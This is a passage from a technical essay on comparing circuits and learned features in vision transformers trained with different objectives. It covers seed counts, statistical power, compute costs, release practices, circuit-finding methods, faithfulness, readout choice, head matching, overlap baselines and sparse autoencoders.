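| Do they differ on average? | 12 and 12 | 0.41σ | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Do they differ on one image set? | 6 and 6 | 0.58σ | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Do they differ in one cell? | 3 and 3 | 0.82σ | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Does the difference depend on the images? | Four groups of 6 | 0.82σ | 1.1 | 2.1 |
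| Does that dependence change with patch width? | Eight groups of 3 | 1.63σ | 2.1 | 4.3 |

Detecting a gap as small as the 0.6 points between Liu and colleagues' models on ImageNet would take about 10 runs per objective with the lower σ and 38 with the higher one. Interactions need more runs to estimate as precisely as main effects, since a two-way interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect.

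These figures assume that the analyst knows $\sigma$ well, but three seeds give only a very rough estimate of it. With one cell, the 95% interval for $\sigma$ runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. Pooling the four cells of one objective narrows this to 0.7 to 1.9 times, and pooling all 16 cells narrows it to 0.8 to 1.3 times. Most of the statistical value of a factorial design comes from this pooling, which is not available in a single comparison of three runs with three others.

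*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), which compares variants of an image classifier over three paired seeds, shows how wide the intervals are without pooling. One variant led another by 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82. For a second pair, the average difference was 0.03 points, with an interval from −1.79 to 1.72. The paper rightly does not call the variants equivalent.

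Statistical adjustment won't make up for missing seeds either. Huang tried to reduce the random variation by adjusting for each run's validation loss a third of the way through training. With 50 runs per model, this narrowed eight of nine confidence intervals by 2% to 9%. With ten runs per model, it widened all nine. Searching hundreds of training statistics for the best predictor usually made things worse.

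Changing the seed can also make an occasional run fail, so results may not follow a normal distribution. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes with ten seeds each. Accuracy was unremarkable in 48 of the 50 runs, but the other two, both at the largest size, had sudden loss spikes and ended with poor scores. If one run in five fails like this, three seeds have a 49% chance of including at least one failure, so an objective's instability would go unnoticed about half the time.

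### Why images, heads and features can't replace seeds

Neither testing a trained model on more images nor fine-tuning it more times reduces the variation between pretraining runs. For a model with 70% accuracy, a test set of 50,000 images leaves a sampling error of 0.2 points. If the pretraining seed adds 0.93 points, the total error for one run is 0.95 points, and using ten times as many test images would reduce it only to 0.93.

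A ViT-Base has 144 attention heads, and a sparse autoencoder may find tens of thousands of features in it. Comparing all of them between one CLIP model and one DINO model can give a tiny p-value, but each objective still has only one training run. The test shows that the two networks differ, but not that the objective caused the difference, because two DINO models trained with different seeds might differ too.

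In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) describe this as the difference between an artifact, meaning one set of trained weights, and the procedure that produced it. They trained the language model BERT with 25 seeds and measured how strongly it linked pronouns with the usual gender of 60 occupations. They then compared two ways of reducing this bias. The p-value was .005 when they allowed only for variation between seeds, .053 when only for variation between occupations, and .132 when for both. So many seeds can't replace test items either.

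The number of seeds should suit the outcome being measured. In the same experiment, accuracy hardly varied between seeds, at 62.6 ± 1.2%, but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Van der Wal and colleagues similarly found that models of one size had consistent accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa between two seeds of typically about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A $\sigma$ estimated from ImageNet accuracy may therefore be far too small for a study of internal features. A pilot with a few seeds of one objective would test this with little compute.

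### What 48 runs would cost

Liu and colleagues trained their ViT-B/16 models on four A100 GPUs over three days, or 288 A100-hours. They don't say whether this total covers one model or both the CLIP and the DINO model. Each model processed 200 million images, which is about 156 passes over a set of 1.28 million images, so this amount of training would suit the factorial design.

A rough calculation suggests that the 288 A100 hours either cover both the CLIP and DINO models or describe only DINO, the slower one. Training a ViT-B/16 on 200 million images takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, and an A100 can perform at most 3.2 × 10²⁰ in 288 hours. CLIP's image encoder would have used 6% of that capacity, which is unusually low. DINO with its default ten crops would have used 27%, and the two models together 33%, both of which are ordinary. The paper doesn't give the number of crops, so this is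 not certain.

The table gives the total for both readings. A 32-pixel patch produces a quarter as many tokens as a 16-pixel patch, so those runs need about a quarter of the compute for the same number of images.

| Assumption | 288 hours per model | 288 hours for two models |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 runs cost the same | 13,824 A100-hours | 6,912 A100-hours |
| The 24 runs with 32-pixel patches cost a quarter | 8,640 A100-hours | 4,320 A100-hours |

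At an assumed price of $2 per A100-hour, the cost ranges from roughly $9,000 to $28,000, excluding tuning, captioning, evaluation and crashed runs. Tuning each objective with ten trials, each a tenth as long as a full run, would add the equivalent of four full runs, although the settings that work best in short trials may not suit full runs.

A university group could train this collection only because the models are small and train briefly. Liu and colleagues put the training time of the official CLIP at 73,000 hours on the older V100 GPU. Forty-eight runs of that size would take about 3.5 million V100-hours.

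### Cheaper versions

The table compares four ways to save compute. It measures cost in runs of average length, so the full design costs 48.

| Version | Cost | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small instead of ViT-Base | About 13 | Evidence about larger models |
| Two objectives instead of four | 24 | The other two objectives |
| Half of the cells, three seeds each | 24 | Separate estimates for aliased effects |
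| A shared first half of training | 30 | The effect of the objective from the start |

Training smaller models would save the most compute, and the language-model suites give some evidence that their results carry over to larger ones. Van der Wal and colleagues measured linguistic information throughout training and found average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between the curves for different model sizes. But all those models shared one objective, and similar curves don't imply that the gap between two objectives stays the same as models grow. The loss spikes also occurred only at the largest size. In vision, DINOv2's high-norm tokens are absent from its Small and Base models, so a ViT-Small collection couldn't be used to study them. I would train all 48 models as ViT-Small and add six ViT-Base runs, three for each of the two objectives that matter most, using one image set and one patch width.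 The extra runs would at least show whether the largest differences persist in a larger model.

**Shared early training** means training one model partway and then continuing it separately with each objective. Each of the 12 combinations of images, patch width and seed needs one shared first half, followed by 48 second halves in total, which is equivalent to 6 + 24 = 30 full runs.

Language-model researchers have used this approach to study changes in data. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) retrained only the last 7% or 21% of a run with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which was enough to reduce measured bias. Sellam and colleagues compared this shortcut with a full run. Continuing each finished BERT for 50,000 steps on text with swapped pronouns lowered the bias score from 0.42 to 0.26, while training on such text from the start for two million steps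 lowered it to 0.19. The shortcut therefore achieved about 70% of the reduction with 2.5% of the steps. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, but 25 seeds of each were too few to show that they were equivalent.

The shortcut is riskier for objectives because the shared part of the run needs an objective too. If it uses DINO, the DINO branch continues as before, while the CLIP branch has to start from DINO's features. Much may already have settled before the switch. Raugel and colleagues found that three measures of similarity between DINOv3 and the brain reached half their final values within the first 0.7% to 4% of training. A late switch is a good test of whether an objective can change an existing structure, but not of whether it would have created that structure.

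Saving intermediate checkpoints requires only extra storage and lets experimenters see when a difference between objectives appears. Checkpoints can't replace extra seeds, because all the checkpoints of a run share its history. They also don't allow experimenters to stop training early. Van der Wal and colleagues needed about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps before statistics of the weights could reliably predict a model's final performance.

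### What to release

Other researchers can only check or extend the collection if they can reconstruct how each model was trained. The release should include:

- **Data order.** Biderman and colleagues provide a tool that rebuilds the exact contents of every training batch. For images, a list of file names isn't enough, because random crops, colour changes and masks also determine what the model receives. The release needs the random state behind them too.
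- **Configurations.** These should list every setting, including defaults, software versions and numerical precision. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) ran all the Pythia models at 32-bit precision because of a known problem with the 16-bit format used in training.
- **Checkpoints throughout training.** Pythia's 154 per model include the starting weights, powers of two up to step 512 and every thousandth step. The same spacing would give about 60 checkpoints in a run of 49,000 updates, or roughly 1 terabyte for 48 ViT-Base models. Adding the optimiser's state triples this but allows others to resume a run or switch its objective. Since batch sizes differ between objectives, the release should also include checkpoints at equal shares of the compute budget.
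- **Results for every seed.** *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) could not apply a stricter criterion to its vision transformer experiments because the original runs hadn't kept the loss for each seed.
- **Separate seeds for weights and data.** At one model size, van der Wal and colleagues released three runs that vary only the initial weights and three that vary only the data. With both kinds, researchers can find out which source of randomness matters more.

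A published data order can be wrong. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) excluded the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model after finding a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and the recorded order. Before release, the experimenters should resume a few runs from saved checkpoints and confirm that the next training steps reproduce the logged losses.

The release should also include failed runs, and experimenters should decide how to handle them before training starts. In *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026), one run failed with invalid numbers in epoch 96 of 100. The paper reports the failure, does not replace the run with a new seed, and leaves it out of the average accuracy. If experimenters kept drawing new seeds until each cell had three successful runs, an objective whose runs fail half the time would look as reliable as one whose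 runs never fail.

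## Comparing circuits across objectives

A planned collection of models removes unwanted differences in training. Comparing the models' circuits then requires further choices, such as which output to explain and which activations to replace. A poor choice can make networks trained with different objectives look different even when they work the same way.

### Finding a circuit

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour, such as recognising zebras. Finding one starts with a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. Components pass information through the residual stream, so an edge runs from each component to every later block.

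Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, searched such graphs in two models, a supervised ViT-B trained on ImageNet and an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 trained on captioned web images. To keep the graphs small, they gave all the heads in a layer one shared input node. For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, this leaves about 2,000 edges. Their search has five steps:

1. **Choose a score.** For zebras, this is the model's score for the category "zebra".
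2. **Make corrupted images.** They took 128 correctly classified photographs per category and paired each with a copy in which software had cut out the object and painted in a plausible background.
3. **Run the model on both versions** and save every component's output.
4. **Patch one edge.** Replace what one component sends to another with its output from the corrupted image.
5. **Prune.** If the score hardly changes, remove the edge permanently and test the next one.

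If $r_u(x)$ is the output of component $u$ on the clean image $x$, and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ is its output on the corrupted image, then component $v$ receives

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \,\big]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest. Each removal changes the network in which the search tests the next edge, so small early differences can grow into quite different circuits.

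The supervised model kept near-perfect accuracy on the target category with fewer than 10% of its edges. In both models, these circuits were about ten times smaller than equally accurate ones from the best gradient-based method. However, the accuracy test uses only images of the target category, so a circuit that answered "zebra" for every image would pass the test for zebras.

An experiment on CLIP gives stronger evidence that the edges matter. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits that let large printed words override the content of a picture, then suppressed the activity associated with those words. This cut the share of images that the words caused CLIP to misclassify from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing the same number of random edges was much less effective.

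### Faithfulness in three models

*Faithfulness* is how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit reproduces. A common version puts it on a scale from an empty circuit to the full model:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the chosen score, $C$ the circuit, $G$ the full graph and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, in which all activations are replaced. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 means it fully restores the model's score. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out components that lower the score.

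*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies this formula to a supervised ViT-B/16, a CLIP ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 ViT-B/14 with registers. The circuit nodes are either individual neurons or sparse autoencoder features. The paper estimates each node's effect from gradients and replaces everything outside the circuit with its median activation. The table gives the average faithfulness, in percent, over a range of circuit sizes on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. The improved search corrects noisy gradients and favours nodes that affect later parts of the circuit.

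| Nodes and search method | Supervised | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, random | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Neurons, basic search | 23.0 | 25.8 | 29.2 |
| Neurons, improved search | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Features, random | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features, basic search | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Features, improved search | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

The supervised model leads CLIP by 12 points in the bottom row and by 29 with neurons and the improved search. With neurons and the basic search, CLIP leads by 6, although those circuits are barely better than random ones. These figures can't establish that supervised training produces more compact circuits, because a low score can mean either that a model spreads its computation widely or that the search method suits that model poorly.

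Although the three models in the study differ in faithfulness, switching off circuit features in one layer reduced the activity of later circuit features by 54% to 55% in all of them. The models differ in training images, patch width and registers as well as objective, so the gap in faithfulness is weak evidence of the objective's effect.

### Choosing a readout

The *readout* is the output or score that the circuit has to explain. A supervised classifier has a score for each category, and CLIP has the similarity between an image and a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra". DINO and MAE have neither, since DINO's training output is a list of unnamed scores and MAE's is a set of pixel values.

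Different readouts can make identical networks appear to have different circuits. Suppose two copies of one network process a photograph of a fire engine with FIRE painted on its side. Some heads write a vector $\mathbf{a}$ that represents the vehicle's shape, and others write a vector $\mathbf{b}$ that represents the lettering. The image vector is $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}$, and the readout is its dot product with some direction $\mathbf{w}$. The contributions below are invented.

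| Readout direction | From shape heads | From lettering heads | Share from lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text "fire engine" | 1.0 | 2.0 | 67% |
| Average vector of fire-engine photographs, most without lettering | 1.0 | 0.2 | 17% |

A researcher who used the text for one copy and the average photograph for the other would conclude that only the first copy relies on reading. There are three main ways to choose a readout for models with different objectives.

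One way to compare circuits across objectives is to fit a linear probe to each model and use its category scores as the readout. The probes share the same photographs, pooling and fitting procedure, but each has its own weights. This tests every model on the same task, but it can create a difference between circuits if the probe reads a token that one objective didn't train, such as MAE's class token. It can also hide a difference. For example, a probe on CLIP may give little weight to the lettering features that strongly affect CLIP's similarity to text, which would make CLIP's circuit look more like DINO's.

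**Image-pair similarity.** This needs no labels for fitting. The researcher chooses an image $x$, a second image $x^+$ that shows the same kind of object, and a third image $x^-$ that doesn't, then scores

$$s(x) = \cos\big(\mathbf{z}(x),\mathbf{z}(x^+)\big) - \cos\big(\mathbf{z}(x),\mathbf{z}(x^-)\big)$$

During the search, only the activations for $x$ change. If $x$ and $x^+$ both show dogs on grass, one model may match them by the dog and another by the grass, so the two circuits will explain different behaviours. Easy comparisons can hide differences in how the models recognise objects, because both models can answer correctly using colour alone. Matching the backgrounds of $x^+$ and $x^-$ reduces both problems.

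**Each model's native output.** This is the right choice for studying how a model performs its training task. But models trained with different objectives perform different tasks, so their circuits could differ even if their encoders were identical. Native outputs can also hide differences when the same cue, such as a distinctive colour, is enough for both tasks.

The best main readout is a linear probe on the average of the patch vectors, which every model has. Image-pair similarity is a useful check because it doesn't require fitting a classifier. Running CLIP with both the probe and its native text similarity would show how much the readout alone changes a circuit. If that change is as large as the difference between CLIP and DINO, researchers can't attribute the difference to the models' objectives.

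### Images, replacements and circuit size

The test images should be the same for every model. Searches usually keep only images that the model classifies correctly, but if each model has its own list, the circuits also come from different images. Keeping only the images that all the models get right solves this, but it favours easy ones, so the researcher should report how many were left out. The number of images also matters, as circuits from repeated searches became steadily more alike when Żukowska and colleagues increased it from 8 to 128 per category.

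Replacement activations determine what the circuit has to explain. An image with the object painted out keeps its background, so the circuit includes little of the computation that depends on background. Median activations remove both. Suppose a supervised model relies heavily on backgrounds and a DINO model doesn't. Painted-out images would largely hide this from a comparison of their circuits, but would still affect faithfulness:

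| Model | Full model's score | Score with the object painted out | Circuit's score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 10 | 2 | 9 | 0.88 |
| Supervised | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0.50 |

Both circuits score one point below the full model. The supervised model's circuit looks much less faithful because that model already scores eight of the ten points from the background alone. Reporting the score for the painted-out images makes this visible, and repeating the search with median activations tests whether the result depends on the choice of replacement activations.

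The rule for keeping components also matters because some heads lower the score. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) switched off each of the 144 heads in a CLIP ViT-B in turn and measured performance on a retrieval task. Removing one harmful head raised average recall by up to 1.2%. A search that keeps only components that raise the score omits such heads, while one that ranks effects by absolute size may include them. A head that harms retrieval could help classification, so which heads count as harmful also depends on the readout.

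Pruning thresholds in raw units don't transfer between models. For the category "tench" (a fish), Żukowska and colleagues used a threshold of 0.051 in the supervised model and 0.001 in CLIP, whose scores are on a much smaller scale. They chose thresholds that kept more than 80% of performance. Setting a common faithfulness level in this way is suitable for comparing how compact the circuits are.

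Measuring overlap requires circuits of equal size. *Jaccard similarity*, the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit, can't exceed 0.5 when one circuit has 20 heads and the other has 40. The safest approach is to plot faithfulness against circuit size for every model, then measure overlap at two or three fixed sizes.

Token count should also stay the same where possible, because a patch-14 model averages or patches many more token activations than a patch-32 model, even when the graph ignores positions. The search can either patch registers along with the image tokens or leave them untouched, but the same rule should apply to every model. Leaving registers untouched would let clean information bypass the circuit.

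### Which layers correspond

Layer 6 of a 12-layer model is not an obvious match for layer 6 of a 24-layer one. Mahaut and Baroni tested whether layers correspond by *relative depth*, the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Their measure, *information imbalance*, asks how well the nearest neighbours in one layer predict those in another:

$$\Delta(A \rightarrow B) = \frac{2}{N}\ \big\langle\, r^B \mid r^A = 1 \,\big\rangle$$

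For each of $N$ images, the measure takes the closest other image in layer $A$ and finds its rank among the first image's neighbours in layer $B$. The average rank, multiplied by $2/N$, is close to 0 if the neighbours in the two layers agree and about 1 if they are unrelated. The measure is asymmetric, since layer $A$ may predict $B$ better than $B$ predicts $A$.

On 10,000 ImageNet-21k images, the best-matching layers of DINOv2, a supervised ViT-L and a supervised ConvNeXt were generally at similar relative depths. The exception was iGPT, a transformer trained to predict an image's next pixel. Nearly all its layers resembled one another and were closest to the early layers of the other models. Its middle layers were the most semantic, and the layers became less so towards the output, so its last layer is a poor counterpart to a classifier's. Matching layers by relative depth is therefore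 a sensible starting point for some objectives but can be misleading for others.

The last layers differed even among the models that followed the rule. DINOv2's late layer predicted the neighbours in the ViT better than the reverse, with an imbalance of 0.4 or less compared with about 0.6. Mahaut and Baroni trace part of this difference to colour, edges and texture, which still helped determine neighbours in DINOv2's late layers but mattered less in the two classifiers. They suggest the training objective as a cause, but DINOv2 was also almost four times as large as the ViT and trained on different images.

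This means the last quarter of DINOv2 may perform computations that the last quarter of a classifier doesn't. The depth at which a step happens can also shift without a change in objective, as Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found when they grew MAE and DINOv3 models from fewer layers. A comparison should therefore align layers by relative depth, check the alignment with a measure such as information imbalance, and repeat the analysis while allowing each layer to match layers near its counterpart.

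### Matching heads by function

Head numbers have no meaning across separately trained models. An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads,

$$\text{Attn}(\mathbf{X}) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{A}_h\, \mathbf{X}\, \mathbf{W}_V^{h}\, \mathbf{W}_O^{h}$$

where $\mathbf{A}_h$ holds the attention weights of head $h$, and the two $\mathbf{W}$ matrices determine what it reads and writes. Swapping all the weights of heads 3 and 7 changes the order of the sum but not the result. Twelve heads have about 479 million possible orders, and the random starting weights decide which one a model ends up with. Numbers are comparable only between models that continued from the same checkpoint, and even there a head's function may change over time.

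Researchers therefore have to identify heads by what they do. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) does this for the last layer of a DINOv3 model with 12 heads. In its example photograph of a man, it rejects heads 5 and 6 because they miss parts of him, and heads 7 and 11 because they include too much background. Heads with these functions would probably have different numbers in another DINOv3 training run.

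A matching procedure that would suit vision transformers comes from language models. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained the same architectures repeatedly with different seeds. They ran every model on the same prompts and compared each pair of heads by the cosine similarity of their attention weights. A head's *stability* is its similarity to the best match in the same layer of another run, averaged over the other runs:

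$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_{j}\ \text{sim}\big(h^{(m)},\, j^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $m$ is the run that contains head $h$, and $j$ ranges over the heads in the same layer of run $n$. In one eight-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores slightly but did not remove the dip. In the deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to have more influence than the others in their layer, so a circuit may rely on the heads that are hardest to match.

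Stability also depended on training settings, improving substantially when Bali and colleagues replaced the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which applies weight decay differently. If models with two different objectives are trained with different weight decay, their heads could therefore differ in repeatability for reasons unrelated to the loss.

The procedure needs several changes for images:

- **Common grid.** Attention maps must cover the same positions. The researcher can remove class tokens and registers, rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, and resample models with different patch widths to one grid. The weight on the removed tokens should be a separate measurement, because some heads attend to little else.
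- **Output as well as attention.** Two heads can attend to the same patch and write different information. A second comparison should ask whether the heads' outputs treat the same pairs of images as similar.
- **One-to-one matches.** Taking the best match for each head allows one generic head to match many others. It also gives models with more heads per layer more chances of a high score. An assignment that uses each head at most once avoids the first problem, and a minimum similarity allows heads without a real counterpart to stay unmatched.
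- **Separate images.** The images used for matching shouldn't be those used to find the circuits. Otherwise, the same accidents of the sample could affect both.

Attention maps also become harder to match as the input gets longer. In the language models, stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. If the same happens with images, a pair of patch-14 models could appear to share fewer heads than a pair of patch-32 models only because smaller patches produce more tokens.

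### Overlap needs two reference points

After matching, suppose a CLIP circuit and a DINO circuit each contain 20 of a ViT-Base's 144 heads. If both were random selections, they would share on average

$$\frac{20 \times 20}{144} \approx 2.8$$

heads. The standard deviation is about 1.4, and sharing six or more would happen about 4% of the time. An overlap of eight heads is therefore well above this chance level.

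That calculation assumes that circuits draw evenly from all layers. If both circuits take all their heads from the last four layers, there are only 48 to choose from, and the chance level rises to 20 × 20 / 48 ≈ 8.3. An overlap of eight would then show only that both circuits are late in the network. If the circuits have $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ heads in layer $\ell$, and each layer has $H$ heads, the chance level that takes depth into account is

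$$O_{\text{chance}} = \sum_\ell \frac{a_\ell\, b_\ell}{H}$$

This formula applies to one-to-one matches within layers. When matches can cross layers or leave heads out, the researcher can estimate the chance level by repeatedly drawing random circuits with the same number of heads per layer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compares feature circuits for different images and makes a simpler correction by subtracting the overlap expected from random sets.

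The second reference point is the overlap between models with the same objective but different seeds. Let $O_{\text{between}}$ be the average overlap between a CLIP model and a DINO model, and let $O_{\text{within}}$ be the average for two CLIP models or two DINO models. A useful summary is

$$R = \frac{O_{\text{between}} - O_{\text{chance}}}{O_{\text{within}} - O_{\text{chance}}}$$

Suppose models trained with different objectives share eight heads, and the chance level is 2.8. If two seeds of one objective share 16 heads, $R$ is 0.39, and the objective appears to change the circuit a great deal. If they share only ten, $R$ is 0.72, and much of the apparent difference is ordinary variation between runs. The overlap between one CLIP model and one DINO model is therefore hard to interpret unless a paper also reports the overlap between seeds. When the chance level differs between pairs of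 models, each pair's overlap needs its own correction before averaging.

Repeating the search on the same model gives an upper limit on the circuit similarity to expect. Żukowska and colleagues mined 20 circuits per category from different samples of images, and the circuits had Jaccard similarities of 0.6 to 0.8. At that similarity, two circuits of 20 heads each would share about 15 to 18 heads. Across categories, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the searches, and edges from attention heads were much less stable than the others. These repeats measure the uncertainty of the search but do not capture the variation between training runs.

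With three seeds for each of two objectives, a permutation test can divide the six models into two groups of three in only ten ways, so its p-value can't fall below 0.1. Repeating the comparison in the four combinations of image set and patch width in the 48-run design raises the number of possible divisions to 10,000 and allows a much smaller p-value.

### Existing comparisons of public models

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of circuits across objectives, in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. They studied how an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 and a DINOv2-Base recognise icons for abstract concepts, such as a burning face for "angry". Their circuits consist of features from *transcoders*, sparse models that imitate the computation of each MLP block. They traced circuits for 3,000 images in three equal groups: icons without the printed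 concept word, icons with it, and images that mainly consist of the word.

CLIP and DINOv2 both relied mostly on simple visual features such as colour and shape, though objects and abstract concepts made up a larger share in later layers. On images with printed words, many of CLIP's paths ended in text features, and such paths were much weaker in DINOv2. Ding and colleagues attribute this difference to DINOv2's lack of training on captions.

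The different readouts could also explain DINOv2's weaker text paths. CLIP's circuits were traced from the image's similarity to the concept word. DINOv2 needed a constructed target, and two were tried: the average vector of the concept's reference images, and a combination of features active in the test image itself. The text paths were weaker with both targets, so the result isn't specific to one of them. But neither target contains a representation of the word as text, and 97% of the full icon collection lacks the printed concept word. An average of such images may give little weight to lettering even if DINOv2 represents it well, as in the fire-engine example. Tracing CLIP from average image vectors too would show how much of the difference comes from the readout.

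The models also trained on different web images, and DINOv2-Base learned from a larger DINOv2 model. Patch width is a less likely explanation, since CLIP's larger patches should make small lettering harder to read. Web-DINO's results suggest that the training images are a more likely one, because selecting training images that contain text greatly improved its reading without any captions.

Faithfulness is a further problem. When Ding and colleagues kept only the traced CLIP circuit, the concept's score was close to its score with every feature removed. Adding back the most active 4% of the other features restored 98% of the full score, whereas the same addition to a random circuit restored less than a quarter. The traced features are important, but they don't produce the behaviour alone, and the missing features might be ones that CLIP and DINOv2 share.

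*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* compares attention maps, not circuits. It uses the maps to separate objects from their backgrounds without further training. DINOv2, with or without registers, did better than CLIP and the supervised DeiT III. This is a useful test of function because it doesn't depend on head numbers, but it doesn't isolate the objective, since the checkpoints also differ in training images and recipe.

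| Study | Objectives | Readout | Main factors left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Żukowska and colleagues | Classification, contrastive | Category scores, text similarity | Training images, readout, score scale |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Classification, self-distillation, contrastive | Category scores | Training images, patch width, registers, model distillation |
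| Ding and colleagues | Contrastive, self-distillation | Text similarity, constructed image targets | Training images, patch width, readout, model distillation |
| *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* | Classification, contrastive, self-distillation | Segmentation from attention maps | Training images, recipe |

All four comparisons use public checkpoints, and none includes a model trained by pixel reconstruction or repeats training on an objective with a new seed. They show that circuit methods work on models from several families. The text paths found by Ding and colleagues are the most promising evidence about objectives, because CLIP's training on captions gives a specific reason to expect them.

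### A checklist for comparing circuits

| | Item | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Models | Use the same training images, architecture, patch width and registers, and train every model directly |
| Fix | Test images | Use one list that every model classifies correctly |
| Fix | Main readout | Fit the same kind of linear probe to the same pooled tokens |
| Fix | Search | Use the same graph, replacement rule, treatment of harmful heads and number of images |
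| Fix | Circuit size | Compare overlap at equal sizes, and compactness at equal faithfulness |
| Vary | Objective and seed | Train at least three seeds per objective, in several combinations of images and patch width |
| Vary | Readout | Repeat with image-pair similarity, and with text similarity for CLIP |
| Vary | Replacement activations | Repeat with painted-out images and median activations |
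| Vary | Layer alignment | Start from relative depth, then allow matches with neighbouring layers |
| Report | Behaviour | Give each model's probe accuracy and its scores on clean and corrupted images |
| Report | Faithfulness | Show the full curve against circuit size, including random circuits |
| Report | Head matching | State the similarity measure, the minimum similarity and the share of heads left unmatched |
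| Report | Overlap | Give the raw overlap, the chance level by layer, the overlap between seeds and the overlap between repeated searches |

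## Comparing learned features across objectives

The most faithful circuits in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* consisted of sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. But a sparse autoencoder is itself a trained model with its own settings and random seed, so two networks pretrained with different objectives can appear to have different features only because their autoencoders differ.

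### Training a sparse autoencoder

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained one autoencoder on a CLIP ViT-B/16 and another on DINOv2. Each takes a patch's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, computes a longer list of features $\mathbf{f}$, and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

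$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero. Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ has length one and gives the direction that a feature adds to the reconstruction. These directions form the *dictionary*. Stevens and colleagues used 100 million 768-dimensional patch vectors from layer 11 of 12, and 24,576 features. A common alternative, the TopK autoencoder, drops the second term and keeps only the $K$ largest feature values.

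The images used to train the autoencoder limit which features it can find. Most studies use ImageNet, which suits a supervised model trained on ImageNet better than one trained on web images. A large dictionary may also split one general feature into several specific ones. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found no agreed values for dictionary size or sparsity in vision transformers, so it used only autoencoders that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained at each layer. Features also differ by layer, and in that study they progressed from colours and lines in early layers to objects in late ones.

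Activation scale is easier to overlook. If one model's activations are ten times larger, the squared error grows 100-fold but the penalty only tenfold, so the same $\lambda$ has a tenth of its effect and more features stay active. Stevens and colleagues avoided this by scaling every vector to length one. However, they chose $\lambda$ and the learning rate by inspecting the resulting features, which doesn't guarantee that CLIP and DINOv2 were treated equally.

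*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides an open toolkit that makes these settings easier to control. It gives access to more than 75 vision and video transformers and includes over 80 trained autoencoders, covering every layer of the CLIP and DINO base models. Users can also train their own autoencoders and crosscoders, a kind of joint dictionary described below. The released autoencoders have 49,152 features each and were trained with one pass over ImageNet. In CLIP ViT-B/32, more than 500 features were active per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token in the language model GPT-2 Small. One possible reason is that each of CLIP's 50 or so tokens covers much more of the input.

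The number of active features also depends on the dictionary. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes images with features from a language model's autoencoder, and reports that on average about 5 are active for CLIP, 8 for the image version of JEPA and 9 for DINOv2. We can't conclude from these averages that CLIP's own representation is sparser, because a dictionary built for language may miss some visual features.

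### How many features return with another seed

The largest test of seed variation uses a language model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in that run. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% recurred in at most 5% of them.

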